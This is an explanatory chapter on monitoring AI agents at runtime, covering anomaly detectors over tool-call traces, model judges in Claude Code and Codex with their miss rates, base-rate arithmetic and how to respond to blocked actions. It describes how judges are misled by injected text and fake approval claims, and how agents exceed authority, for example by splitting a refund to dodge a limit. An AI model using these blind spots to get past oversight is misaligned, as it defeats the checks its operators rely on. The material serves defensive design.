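Written rules and fixed plans require someone to work out in advance what the agent should do. A shop with thousands of recorded runs could instead have software learn what a normal run looks like and flag the ones that don't fit. It could also show each proposed action to a second language model and ask whether the action makes sense. Either method can catch a deviation that nobody wrote a rule for, but both sometimes flag legitimate work and miss real violations.

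### Learning a profile from recorded runs

The idea is older than language models. In the 1990s, Stephanie Forrest and colleagues recorded the system calls that Unix programs made during normal work and stored every short sequence of consecutive calls from the recordings. If a program later produced many sequences that weren't stored, they treated this as a sign of a break-in.

An agent's tool calls form a similar recording, but a correct run can take its steps in several orders. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tries to identify which orders matter. It needs only the tool calls, with their inputs and results, which a gateway can log. One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up symptom keywords, gets a list of recommended departments, and fetches a checklist from each. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry,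 and the agent may contact either first.

TraceAegis learns a profile in three steps and then checks new runs against it:

1. It assigns each tool to a level, starting from the earliest position at which the tool appears in the recordings. Tools that appear in both orders, like the two departments, end up on the same level.
2. It splits each run into units that contain one tool from each level. The run above becomes one unit ending in orthopaedics and another ending in psychiatry.
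3. A language model turns each unit into a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics", and merges rules that share a sequence of tools. The merged rule might accept knee pain or arm pain.
4. For a new run, a structure check compares each unit with the recorded sequences. If they all match, a language model checks whether the conditions also fit the learned rules.

A run that contacts orthopaedics before looking up any symptoms fails the structure check. A run that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the structure check but should fail the semantic check.

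Levels can't represent every constraint on order. Suppose the shop's recordings include all three correct sequences for the coffee grinder. Verification sometimes comes before the lookup and sometimes after it, so they share a level. Verification and approval also occur in both orders, so approval joins the same level. The profile then accepts the lookup and the approval in either order, although the supervisor needs to see the price before approving. The shop would also still need its explicit rule, because a refund with no verification would pass the structure check if each of its remaining units appeared in the recordings, as they do here.

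### How well TraceAegis worked

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent and on one that submits purchasing requests. For each agent, they generated 1,300 normal runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs followed unfamiliar sequences, often because of a malicious request or tool result. The other half followed familiar sequences with the wrong content, such as sending a request for an audit service to the equipment division.

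They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision *P* (the share of alarms that are real) with recall *R* (the share of abnormal runs that the detector flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A score of 1 means no mistakes, and a low value of either *P* or *R* lowers it. The best result for the hospital agent was 0.965, from a precision of 0.967 and a recall of 0.963. The best for purchasing was 0.936. The paper's introduction appears to swap the two results, giving 0.93 for healthcare and 0.96 for purchasing.

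The profile helped most when a run's sequence looked familiar but its content was wrong. The open model GPT-OSS-120B found 13 of the 150 purchasing runs of this kind without the profile and 130 with it. Removing the levels lowered the same model's F1 score for the hospital agent from 0.948 to 0.499, because the rules then mixed up visits to different departments.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities. In one attack, text hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for this trial, so it doesn't show whether the company could use the system every day.

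### AgentGuardian's learned rules

TraceAegis flags a run for investigation, but a learned profile can also block individual calls. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) collects runs during a trial period and builds a control-flow graph from them. The graph has an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one recorded run. During enforcement, each call has to continue a path in the graph. For example, a research agent might have to list files before reading one, but could then read several in a row.

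AgentGuardian also learns limits on each tool's inputs. It converts each recorded call into a list of 150 numbers representing its text, time of day, duration and other properties, and groups similar calls. For each group it derives numerical limits and a text pattern, which a language model then simplifies. A call passes if it fits any group.

The paper's example rule allows more than its caption describes. According to the caption, a research agent can read text files only in two folders, Cars and AI. But the pattern's third alternative matches any path without spaces, so the agent could also read text files in other folders. Someone reviewing learned rules would have to catch this kind of mistake.

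Abaev and colleagues used AgentGuardian to learn rules for two applications from 60 runs each. They then tested each application with 40 legitimate requests and 10 that the rules should stop. AgentGuardian missed 2 of the 20 bad requests and blocked 8 of the 80 legitimate ones. With so few bad requests, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 1% to 32%. Some of the bad requests were also easy to spot, such as one with two @ signs in the email address.

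Half of the false blocks involved unusually long inputs or processing times, and the rest involved legitimate sequences that hadn't appeared in the 60 recorded runs. Recording more runs would probably reduce the second group, and it also makes the patterns stricter. After only 10 runs, the pattern for one tool accepted any text.

Text patterns remain a poor defence for free text, such as the body of an email to a customer. Abaev and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns can't reliably distinguish a harmless instruction from a hostile one. The method also assumes that the agent broke no rules during the trial period.

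### Can a general model find the fault?

The shop could skip the profile and ask a language model to check each run for mistakes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, tested this on 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. They took successful runs, altered one step in each, and had a model continue from there. In the resulting runs, the agent made an error, repeated useless steps, or carried on although the task was finished or impossible. Half of the 63,484 runs in the full set were abnormal.

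| Model | Recall | Faulty step identified |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 28.5% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 64.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.6% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD (Qwen3-4B with extra training) | 82.5% | 53.8% |

A model got credit for identifying the step only if it gave the step's number and described the fault in roughly the right words. The researchers required the description because models often guessed the number without finding the fault.

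The extra training clearly helped, though TrajAD still got roughly one run in six wrong. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, so the results don't support the paper's conclusion that general-purpose models fail at locating errors regardless of scale. A current frontier model might do much better. The training transferred only partly to a kind of task left out of the training data. TrajAD detected abnormal runs there about as well as a version trained on everything, but it identified the faulty step in 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for that version.

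TrajAD checks the run at intervals, after the steps have happened. It proposes returning to the point before the faulty step and trying again. This may work for a draft or a local file, but not for a sent email.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

These tests contain far more abnormal runs than a shop is likely to have. Suppose the shop's agents handle 100,000 runs a day, 10 of them abnormal, and a detector flags 95% of abnormal runs and 2% of normal ones. It would catch 9 or 10 of the abnormal runs, but also flag about 2,000 of the 99,990 normal ones.

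If *r* is the recall, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of runs that are abnormal, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)) = 9.5 / (9.5 + 1,999.8) ≈ 0.5%

The same detector looks excellent when abnormal runs are common:

| Share of runs that are abnormal | Real alarms per 100,000 runs | False alarms per 100,000 runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
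| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% |
| 19% | 18,050 | 1,620 | 92% |
| 1% | 950 | 1,980 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 9.5 | 2,000 | 0.5% |

Abnormal runs make up 19% of the TraceAegis dataset for each agent, but probably about half of the runs tested. The published precision, recall and accuracy are consistent with each other only if the test included about 300 normal runs alongside the 300 abnormal ones. If so, TraceAegis flagged between 3% and 8% of normal runs with its two best models, which would mean roughly 3,300 to 7,700 false alarms a day for the shop. AgentGuardian's false-alarm rate in its small test would mean 10,000 blocked customers.

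An employee would need 100 hours to review one day's 2,000 false alarms at three minutes each. Many would be unusual but legitimate cases, like that of the customer who couldn't remember which order her lamp was in.

For half of the alarms to be real, the detector must flag no more than about one in 10,000 normal runs. Confirming a rate that low takes many normal runs. By the rule of three, even a detector that raised no false alarms in 1,300 normal runs might have a true false-alarm rate of 0.23%, or 230 false alarms a day.

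A second check on the flagged runs can help if its errors differ from those of the first. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 90% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 8 or 9 real ones remain, which a small team could review.

### What a model judge receives and returns

The second check can be another language model, often called a judge. Some of the most detailed public figures on judges come from coding agents, whose developers use them instead of asking a person to approve each command.

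Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such judge in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Harmless actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without it, and so do edits inside the project folder. For most other actions, the judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, including the one awaiting a decision. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, because they might lead it to approve something dangerous. It also doesn't receive tool results, where planted instructions usually appear.

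Anthropic also tried giving the judge other combinations of inputs. The judge did worse on a set of real mistakes when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

The judge works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage reviews the same information and reasons before deciding. After a block, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.

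OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, uses a judge only when an action needs to leave the sandbox, a restricted environment in which the agent can work freely. The judge receives the planned action and recent context (OpenAI, *Running Codex safely*) and returns a decision and a rationale (OpenAI, *Auto-review*). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the judge, which denied seven.

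*ShieldAgent* (2025) splits the judgment into smaller questions. It takes rules from a written policy, retrieves similar past cases, and uses tools to check whether each condition in a rule is true. This should make a verdict easier to audit than a single yes or no about the whole action, although a model can still get a condition wrong.

Judges also add a delay, since each verdict requires at least one more model call. Anthropic's first stage keeps the delay short by producing a single token, and the second stage can reuse most of the first stage's computation. OpenAI monitors the added delay. Neither company's account gives the delay in seconds, so a shop would have to measure it.

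### Published error rates

Anthropic tested its judge on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false blocks, but it also releases some dangerous actions that the first had caught. The 17% represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 30%.

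In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the judge's instructions, but each change did more harm than good.

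Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a long task. If the shop's judge wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls and its errors were independent, about 4% of runs with ten checked calls would contain a false block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct.

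OpenAI's judge approved 99.1% of a sample of actions that users had approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent exceeded its authority, and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run code, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues included other kinds of injection, such as those that delete data, the judge caught 90.2% of the injections. They say most of the additional misses weren't serious. These tests differ too much from Anthropic's for a useful comparison of the two judges.

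Outside testing has produced a wider range of results. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's judge with synthetic examples. After Anthropic used some of the results to improve the judge, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement carried over to attacks that Anthropic hadn't received. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. No attacks succeeded against the three Claude models with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded with the safeguards off, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of that result. The judge mattered more for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83% succeeded with OpenAI's judge.

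Ambiguous requests seem to be much harder to judge. *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand account on besthub.dev, describes a test that deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 permitted ones. Some of the missed actions were of kinds the judge never reviews, but it still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions of the kinds it does review. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also mentions AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some unauthorised actions when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

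### What judges add and how they fail

The main reason to use a model judge is that it can compare an action with the user's request. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full control of the account. The judge blocked the call because the role granted more access than the user had requested. A written rule could forbid that role altogether, but then nobody could assign it when they needed to.

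A judge might stop the shop's agent from refunding an order if the customer only asked when her parcel would arrive. It could also check the agent's email against the order record and detect a false reason for refusing a refund.

One argument against judges is that a model may give different answers to the same question, and a new version may interpret the policy differently from the old one. This makes it hard to meet Kaptein and colleagues' requirement that an auditor be able to reproduce every verdict. Replacing the judge could also change which customers get refunds, since the models that Borkakoty and colleagues tested often disagreed about identical return requests.

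The judge may also read the same misleading text as the agent. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled OpenAI's judge into approving commands that users hadn't authorised, and they don't expect such judges ever to offer firm guarantees. Anthropic avoids part of the problem by withholding tool results from its judge, but an injected instruction could still lead the agent to make a call that looks consistent with the user's request.

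Withholding tool results would protect the shop less than it protects Claude Code. Claude Code's judge can treat the user's messages as evidence of permission because the user is usually the person the agent works for, but the shop's messages come from customers. A customer who wrote "the support team has approved this refund" could mislead both models. The shop should therefore mark the ticket as a claim to check against its own records, though the judge may still not treat it as one.

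When one agent delegates a task to another, the second agent's judge receives the first agent's instruction as if a user had written it, a problem CaMeL's planning models share. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's actions before its results go back to the first.

### When to block and when to alert

Whether a suspicious verdict should stop an action depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *q* be the probability that an alarm is real, *L* the loss if a bad action goes through, and *C* the cost of blocking a legitimate one. Blocking costs less on average than letting the action through if

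*qL* > (1 − *q*)*C*

The detector with 2,000 false alarms a day raises about 210 false alarms for every real one, so blocking is worthwhile only if a bad action costs more than 210 times as much as a false block. Suppose a false block costs the shop $5 in staff time and goodwill. A wrong $140 refund costs only 28 times that, so the shop should let the refund through and record the alarm. If the agent is about to email the whole customer list to an outside address, and the shop estimates the damage at $50,000, the shop should block the email even though the alarm is probably false.

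An alert is most useful when someone can still undo the action, as with many refunds. But nobody will read 2,000 alerts a day. The shop could log most of them for occasional sampling and notify someone only when several involve the same customer or outside address. OpenAI made a similar trade-off with a model that reviews code, accepting that it would find somewhat fewer faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people stop using a check that is slow or noisy.

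The judge's approval shouldn't override a written rule. If the rules on verification, approval and amount run first, the judge only examines refunds that have already passed them. If it approves one by mistake, the result is no worse than having no judge.

When a record can show whether an action is allowed, the monitor should check the record instead of using a model judge. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gives the example of a refund that is allowed while someone's delegated authority is active and forbidden once that authority is revoked. The call is identical in both cases, so a judge that receives only the call can't tell them apart, but a rule that looks up the delegation can.

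## What happens when an action fails the check

When the monitor rejects a refund, the enforcement layer can refuse the call and let the agent try again, correct the call, ask a person, pause or end the task, undo earlier steps, or hand the customer's ticket to a simpler procedure. "Block" can mean more than one of these responses. Kaptein and colleagues use it for stopping the action and ending the task, while in Claude Code a blocked agent keeps working and looks for another way.

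### Refusing or correcting a call

The least disruptive response is to refuse one call and return the reason to the model in place of the tool's result. A reason helps, as ActPlane's tests showed, but a badly worded one can prompt the agent to evade the rule. If the message says only that refunds above $100 need approval, the agent may split a $140 refund into two of $70. The message should name the next permitted step, here requesting approval for the full $140. It also shouldn't contain anything the shop wants to keep from customers, such as how its fraud checks work, because the agent may repeat it in an email.

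An agent can also keep proposing calls that the layer refuses. Anthropic's Claude Code therefore stops the agent after three refusals in a row or 20 in one session and asks the user what to do. If no user is available, the program ends.

The layer can also correct the call. When the agent proposes a $95 refund for the $40 teapot, the layer could lower the amount to $40 and let the refund go ahead. This works only when a trusted record contains exactly one right value, as the order record does for the price. The layer couldn't correct a misleading email this way, because no record contains the right wording. The layer must also report the change to the model, which will otherwise tell the customer to expect $95.

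When text fails a check, the layer can ask the model to correct it. In a demonstration for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a bank's agent emails account summaries to customers. Its first draft contains a full account number and an exact balance. A check on the draft returns an instruction to show only the last four digits and round the amount, and the second draft does both. Two stricter rules then apply to the call that sends the email, but they cover only credentials and internal system data. If the agent skipped the draft and called the email tool directly, the full account number would apparently get through, and only the system prompt instructs the agent to write a draft first. The bank should repeat the account-number check on the outgoing call.

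### Stopping partway through a task

To pause a task, the layer has to save the path so far and resume from it when a person answers. The monitor should evaluate its rules again just before it releases the action, because the facts may change during the pause. If a supervisor takes two hours to approve the grinder refund, for example, another agent may already have refunded the same order through the chat channel. The pause also needs a deadline, or the ticket may stay open forever. While the task is paused, the layer has to hold every other action from the same turn, but Khan found that several frameworks fail to do this.

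Ending the task makes sense when the agent is stuck in a loop or seems to be following an attacker's instructions. But the layer may stop the agent between two steps that both need to happen. Suppose the shop adds a tool that marks an order as refunded in its own database. The agent refunds $140 for the grinder and then proposes to mark the order, but that call exceeds the limit on steps, so the layer ends the task. The payment service has sent the money, but the order record shows no refund. When the customer writes again about her refund, a second agent finds an order that seems to qualify and refunds the $140 again.

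The shop could prevent this by combining the payment and the database update in one tool, so that the agent can't do one without proposing the other. That tool should write "refund pending" in the order record before it contacts the payment service, because it too could crash between the two steps. The shop could also send the payment service a reference that depends only on the order. Many payment services don't pay again when they receive a repeated reference. A reference based on the agent's run wouldn't prevent a second payment, because the second agent would have a new one.

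Undoing earlier steps requires a reverse action for each of them. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed this for long database operations in 1987, under the name "saga". If a later step fails, the software runs the reverse actions for the completed steps, starting with the most recent. The shop can easily remove a mark from an order record. It may be able to cancel a refund that the bank hasn't processed yet, but it can't recall an email, only send a correction. A reverse action can also fail, or run after the customer has already spent the refund.

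### Handing over to a simpler procedure

Control engineers have long used simple backups for complicated software. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs a machine, with a much simpler one on standby that engineers can analyse thoroughly. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the complex one is about to endanger the machine. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, which had a new main flight controller and a backup that used control laws from the older 747.

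The decision module has to switch while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Engineers first work out the states in which this is possible, and the module switches before the machine leaves them. If an aircraft has already stalled close to the ground, switching to the simple controller may not help.

For the shop, the simple procedure could be the fixed refund program described earlier, or a queue for staff and a standard email telling the customer that a colleague will reply. Before each refund or email, the monitor would have to check whether this procedure could still take over afterwards. If the agent has already promised a customer $900, staff can apologise, but they can't cleanly withdraw the promise. Customer complaints don't follow equations of motion, so the shop has to list by hand the steps that would prevent a clean takeover.

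The backup also has to work when the agent fails. If both depend on the same order database, an outage there disables both. A staff queue has limited capacity, and a faulty rule could fill it with thousands of tickets in a morning.

### When the monitor itself is unavailable

Sometimes the monitor crashes or times out and returns no verdict. A layer that fails closed then blocks actions until the monitor recovers, while a layer that fails open allows them. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default when regulations require the controls. They recommend running backup monitors and treating a timeout as a block. However, when the layer fails closed, a monitor outage can stop every agent in the organisation.

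The checks in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open. If one crashes, the software records the error and lets the call through, so a programming mistake can't block legitimate work. That is reasonable on a benchmark with simulated flight bookings. In the shop, an attacker could bypass the check by crashing it, for example with an oddly formatted order number.

The shop can decide this separately for each tool. During an outage, its agent could keep reading tickets while refunds and emails wait. When the monitor recovers, it should check each waiting action against the current records.

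### The expected cost of each response

When the monitor works but isn't certain, we can extend the earlier comparison of blocking and allowing to include human review. Suppose a violation costs the shop $995 on average and a false block again costs $5. If *p* is the probability that an action is a violation, allowing it costs 995*p* on average and blocking it costs 5(1 − *p*), so blocking is cheaper when *p* is above 5/(5 + 995), or 0.5%. The shop should therefore block even an action that is 99% likely to be legitimate.

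Suppose a person can review the action for $2 and never makes a mistake. Review is cheaper than allowing the action when 995*p* > 2, so when *p* is above about 0.2%. It is cheaper than blocking the action when 2 < 5(1 − *p*), so when *p* is below 60%.

| Probability of a violation | Allow | Block | Error-free review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Allow |
| 0.5% | $4.98 | $4.98 | $2.00 | Review |
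| 10% | $99.50 | $4.50 | $2.00 | Review |
| 80% | $796.00 | $1.00 | $2.00 | Block |

### How carefully people review requests

Human reviewers can miss dangerous actions. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in Claude Code, which asked them to approve commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Claude Code's model judge blocked 89% of the same commands.

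The testers were in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was using the study to justify replacing manual approval with its judge, so an independent replication would be useful. Even so, a shop that relies on approvals shouldn't assume its supervisors catch most bad refunds.

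Figures from ordinary use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. They may examine a plan more carefully because it is a larger decision, but they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

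These error rates change the cost calculation considerably. If a reviewer catches a share *r* of violations and approves every legitimate action, review costs

2 + 995*p*(1 − *r*)

| Violations the reviewer catches | When review is cheapest |
|---|---|
| 100% | *p* between 0.2% and 60% |
| 90% | *p* between 0.2% and 2.9% |
| 50% | *p* between 0.4% and 0.6% |
| 13.6% | Never |

Review is never the cheapest option when the reviewer catches fewer than about 40% of violations. Even if the reviewer catches nine in ten, review is worthwhile only when *p*, the probability that the action is a violation, is low, because each missed violation costs $995. When *p* is 10%, blocking the action is the cheapest option for the shop.

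The catch rate also seems to fall as requests increase, so sending more actions for review may make each review less reliable. Kaptein and colleagues argue that a policy should decide when to ask a person and what that person needs to see. For the grinder, a supervisor could see the price, the proposed refund, the delivery date and any earlier refunds on one screen. A wrong amount would be easier to notice there than in a transcript of the whole run. Approval can still come too late, because the agent may have broken a rule before requesting it.

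### Combining the scores of several policies

The cost calculation needs a single probability for each action, but several policies may each return their own score. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into

*v* = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

where *v* is the probability that the action violates at least one policy. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.352. If any policy returns 1, *v* is also 1, so with ordinary yes-or-no rules a single violation is enough.

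For scores between 0 and 1, the formula is correct only if the violations are independent. Suppose the two policies with scores of 0.1 both check an email for card numbers and always give the same result. The second adds no information, so the combined score should be 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. With ten copies of one policy that returns 0.1, the formula gives 0.65, although the real probability is still 0.1.

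Kaptein and colleagues claim that the combined score doesn't grow artificially with the number of policies, but later acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. This is a serious problem when the threshold is as low as the shop's 0.5%. Ten policies that each return 0.06% have a combined score of 0.6%, so the shop would block the action. If all ten measure the same risk, the real probability is 0.06%, and the shop should allow the action.

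One remedy is to group the policies that check for the same thing and combine only the highest score from each group. The scores would also have to be real probabilities, which graduated scores like the one for data exfiltration are not.

### Whether agents recover after a refusal

The $5 cost of a false block assumes that the refusal disrupts the customer's request. If the agent quickly finds another way to complete it, the cost is much lower. Palumbo and colleagues tested how well agents cope with refusals by running FORGE on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from tau2-bench. Three models attempted each task four times with FORGE and four times without it. The agents had the written policy in their prompts either way.

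| Model | Airline, no FORGE | Airline, FORGE | Retail, no FORGE | Retail, FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 82.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.5% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 87.3% |
| Average | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.3% | 87.4% |

After FORGE refused a call, agents still completed the task in 52 of 68 airline runs and 108 of 131 retail runs. For each model, the researchers also separated the tasks in which FORGE refused at least one call from the rest. In the airline tasks with refusals, average success rose from 38.6% without FORGE to 69.7% with it. In the other airline tasks, it was 84.8% both with and without FORGE, so the refusals probably caused the improvement.

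Gemini's airline result fell by three runs out of 200. The loss came entirely from tasks in which FORGE refused nothing, so it was probably due to chance.

*Reason Less, Verify More*, published in July 2026, tested four much simpler checks on the same 50 airline tasks. Each check is a short function that reads the database before a call changes it. One blocks the cancellation of bookings that don't qualify. With the checks, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and from 30.8% to 43.1% in a repetition with three times as many runs. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. Palumbo and colleagues found a similar gain for GPT-5.2 with a different monitor, which makes the result more convincing.

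The cancellation check produced nearly all of the benefit. An audit found that all 161 of its refusals were correct. In one task, a customer lies to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The agent completed this task correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them, because the cancellation check relied on the database instead of what the customer said.

The check on baggage changes was wrong in 40 of its 42 refusals, and removing it from a larger set of checks raised the success rate. An inaccurate check can therefore reduce the number of tasks completed, even when it stops a few violations.

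Correct refusals didn't always lead to a completed task either. In the 26 tasks where a check refused an action, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, so about two-thirds of the runs still failed. In one task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

The checks did not help on eight retail tasks, where success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. The retail tools already reject many forbidden changes, and a bug in the added checks blocked corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. The airline checks were written and tested on the same set of tasks, so the improvement there might be smaller on new tasks.

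Some refusals are avoidable. In the MALADE tests described earlier, FORGE refused 40 queries because the agents hadn't yet obtained approval. These refusals lengthened the average run by about 13%, or roughly three seconds per refusal, and raised its cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. Putting the approval rule in the agents' prompts might have prevented many of them.

Agents recover much less often when the rules forbid something the task requires. On AgentDojo without an attack, agents completed only 36 of the 151 runs in which FORGE's provenance rules blocked a call. With the FIDES-style labels, they completed 10 of 287 such runs. The tau2-bench agents could often correct a mistake, such as a refund to the wrong payment method, but an agent that needs to act on an untrusted document may have no permitted alternative, even with a clear error message.

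The shop should therefore estimate the cost of a false block separately for each rule. If the agent can usually recover within seconds, a false block may cost only a few cents. A $2 review is then never the cheapest response, so the shop should block the action first and involve a person only if the agent gets stuck. If a block leaves the agent with no permitted way to finish, the full $5 is a more realistic estimate, and the layer should send the ticket straight to staff.

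## Where the policies come from and how they are checked

An enforcement layer applies each rule as written, including any mistakes in it. FORGE's guarantee, for example, covers only the policy it is given, and Palumbo and colleagues treat writing a correct policy as a separate task. If the shop leaves out a condition, the monitor can't infer it.

### Turning one sentence into a rule

Suppose the shop's managers relax the approval rule and put this sentence in the staff handbook: "Refunds over 100 dollars need a manager's approval unless the item arrived damaged." A new employee would probably feel able to follow it. A programmer who has to turn it into a rule needs answers to several questions:

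- Does the limit apply to each item, each refund or the whole order? A customer who returns two $60 lamps gets $120 back, although neither lamp cost more than $100.
- Who establishes that the item arrived damaged? The ticket is the quickest source, but anyone can claim damage in a ticket. A warehouse inspection is more reliable and might take a week.
- If only one of two items arrived damaged, does the exception cover the refund for both?
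- How long does an approval last? It could cover one refund, everything on the ticket, or any refund to that customer on the same day.

Two careful programmers might write these rules:

```
Rule A: deny issue_refund
    if  any returned item cost more than 100
    and the ticket does not report that item as damaged
    and no manager has approved a refund on this ticket

Rule B: deny issue_refund
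    if  this refund + earlier refunds on the order > 100
    and the warehouse has not recorded every returned item as damaged
    and no manager has approved this exact amount in the last 24 hours
```

A customer returns a $130 lamp and a $60 clock, and writes that the lamp arrived cracked. The warehouse hasn't received the parcel yet, and no manager has looked at the ticket. Rule A allows the $190 refund, because the lamp is the only item above $100 and the ticket reports it as damaged. Rule B denies the refund. Both rules are consistent with the sentence in the handbook, and the choice between them depends on how much fraud the shop expects and how long it is willing to make customers wait.

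Palumbo and colleagues had to make a similar choice for tau2-bench, where the agent needs the customer's confirmation before it changes anything. Their airline rule accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation and doesn't tie it to a particular booking, so a "yes" to one change could allow another. Their stricter retail rule accepts an older confirmation only if the agent's proposal matched the call it is now making and concerned the same order.

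### Rules written by hand

The shop could have someone who knows the business settle these questions and write the rules. That takes work; the airline and retail policies for FORGE each needed several dozen Datalog rules. Even a sensible rule can miss a case. FORGE's provenance rule on destinations would have allowed a call with an empty destination field, because there was no destination to check, so Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule for that case.

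In a large company, several people may write rules for the same agent. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how to combine policies set by the company's platform, a team, a user and the agent's developer. The agent may use only the tools that every level permits, the smallest budget applies, and every level's approval requirements must be met. A team can therefore tighten the company's policy but can't loosen it. For example, if the platform allows refunds up to $500 and the team allows $100, the limit is $100.

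Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, object that nobody can write fixed rules for every situation a general-purpose agent will meet. Deleting an email is fine if the user asked the agent to clear out junk, but harmful if the agent was only supposed to summarise the inbox. A fixed rule has to allow deletion in both cases or forbid it in both. This objection is strong for a personal assistant but matters much less for an agent that only handles refunds. Tsai and Bagdasarian accept that existing access controls may suit agents with a narrow purpose.

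### Turning company documents into code

Many companies already have their rules in documents written for staff. Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows*, use language models to turn such documents into guards, which are functions that run just before a tool does. The work happens in two stages before the agent goes into service:

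1. A model goes through the document and links each requirement to the tools it concerns. In tau-bench's airline policy, for example, the tool that cancels a booking gets the 24-hour cancellation window, the insurance conditions and the need for the customer's explicit confirmation. For each requirement, the model also records the supporting passages and invents examples of requests that comply with it or break it.
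2. A second step turns those examples into tests, and a model writes the guard's code. If the code fails a test or a type check, the model tries again, until everything passes or it runs out of attempts.

Once the agent is running, a guard can read a tool call's arguments, the conversation and the company's data. If the call breaks a rule, the agent gets an explanation and revises its plan.

In the first stage, GPT-4o, the best model overall, found 77% of the passages that the researchers had linked to the tools by hand, and 88% of the passages it picked were correct. Its F1 score fell from 0.80 to between 0.65 and 0.73 when the researchers added irrelevant rules to the document, which is a concern because real company documents are often long and untidy. Zwerdling and colleagues consider missed passages worse than incorrect ones, since an expert can delete an incorrect passage more easily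 than notice a missing one.

For the second stage, the researchers wrote 61 tests. Guards written by GPT-4.1 passed an average of 82% of them when the model worked from the researchers' links, and 75% when it worked from GPT-4o's. The guards failed more often on permitted requests than on forbidden ones, because faulty code kept them from finishing.

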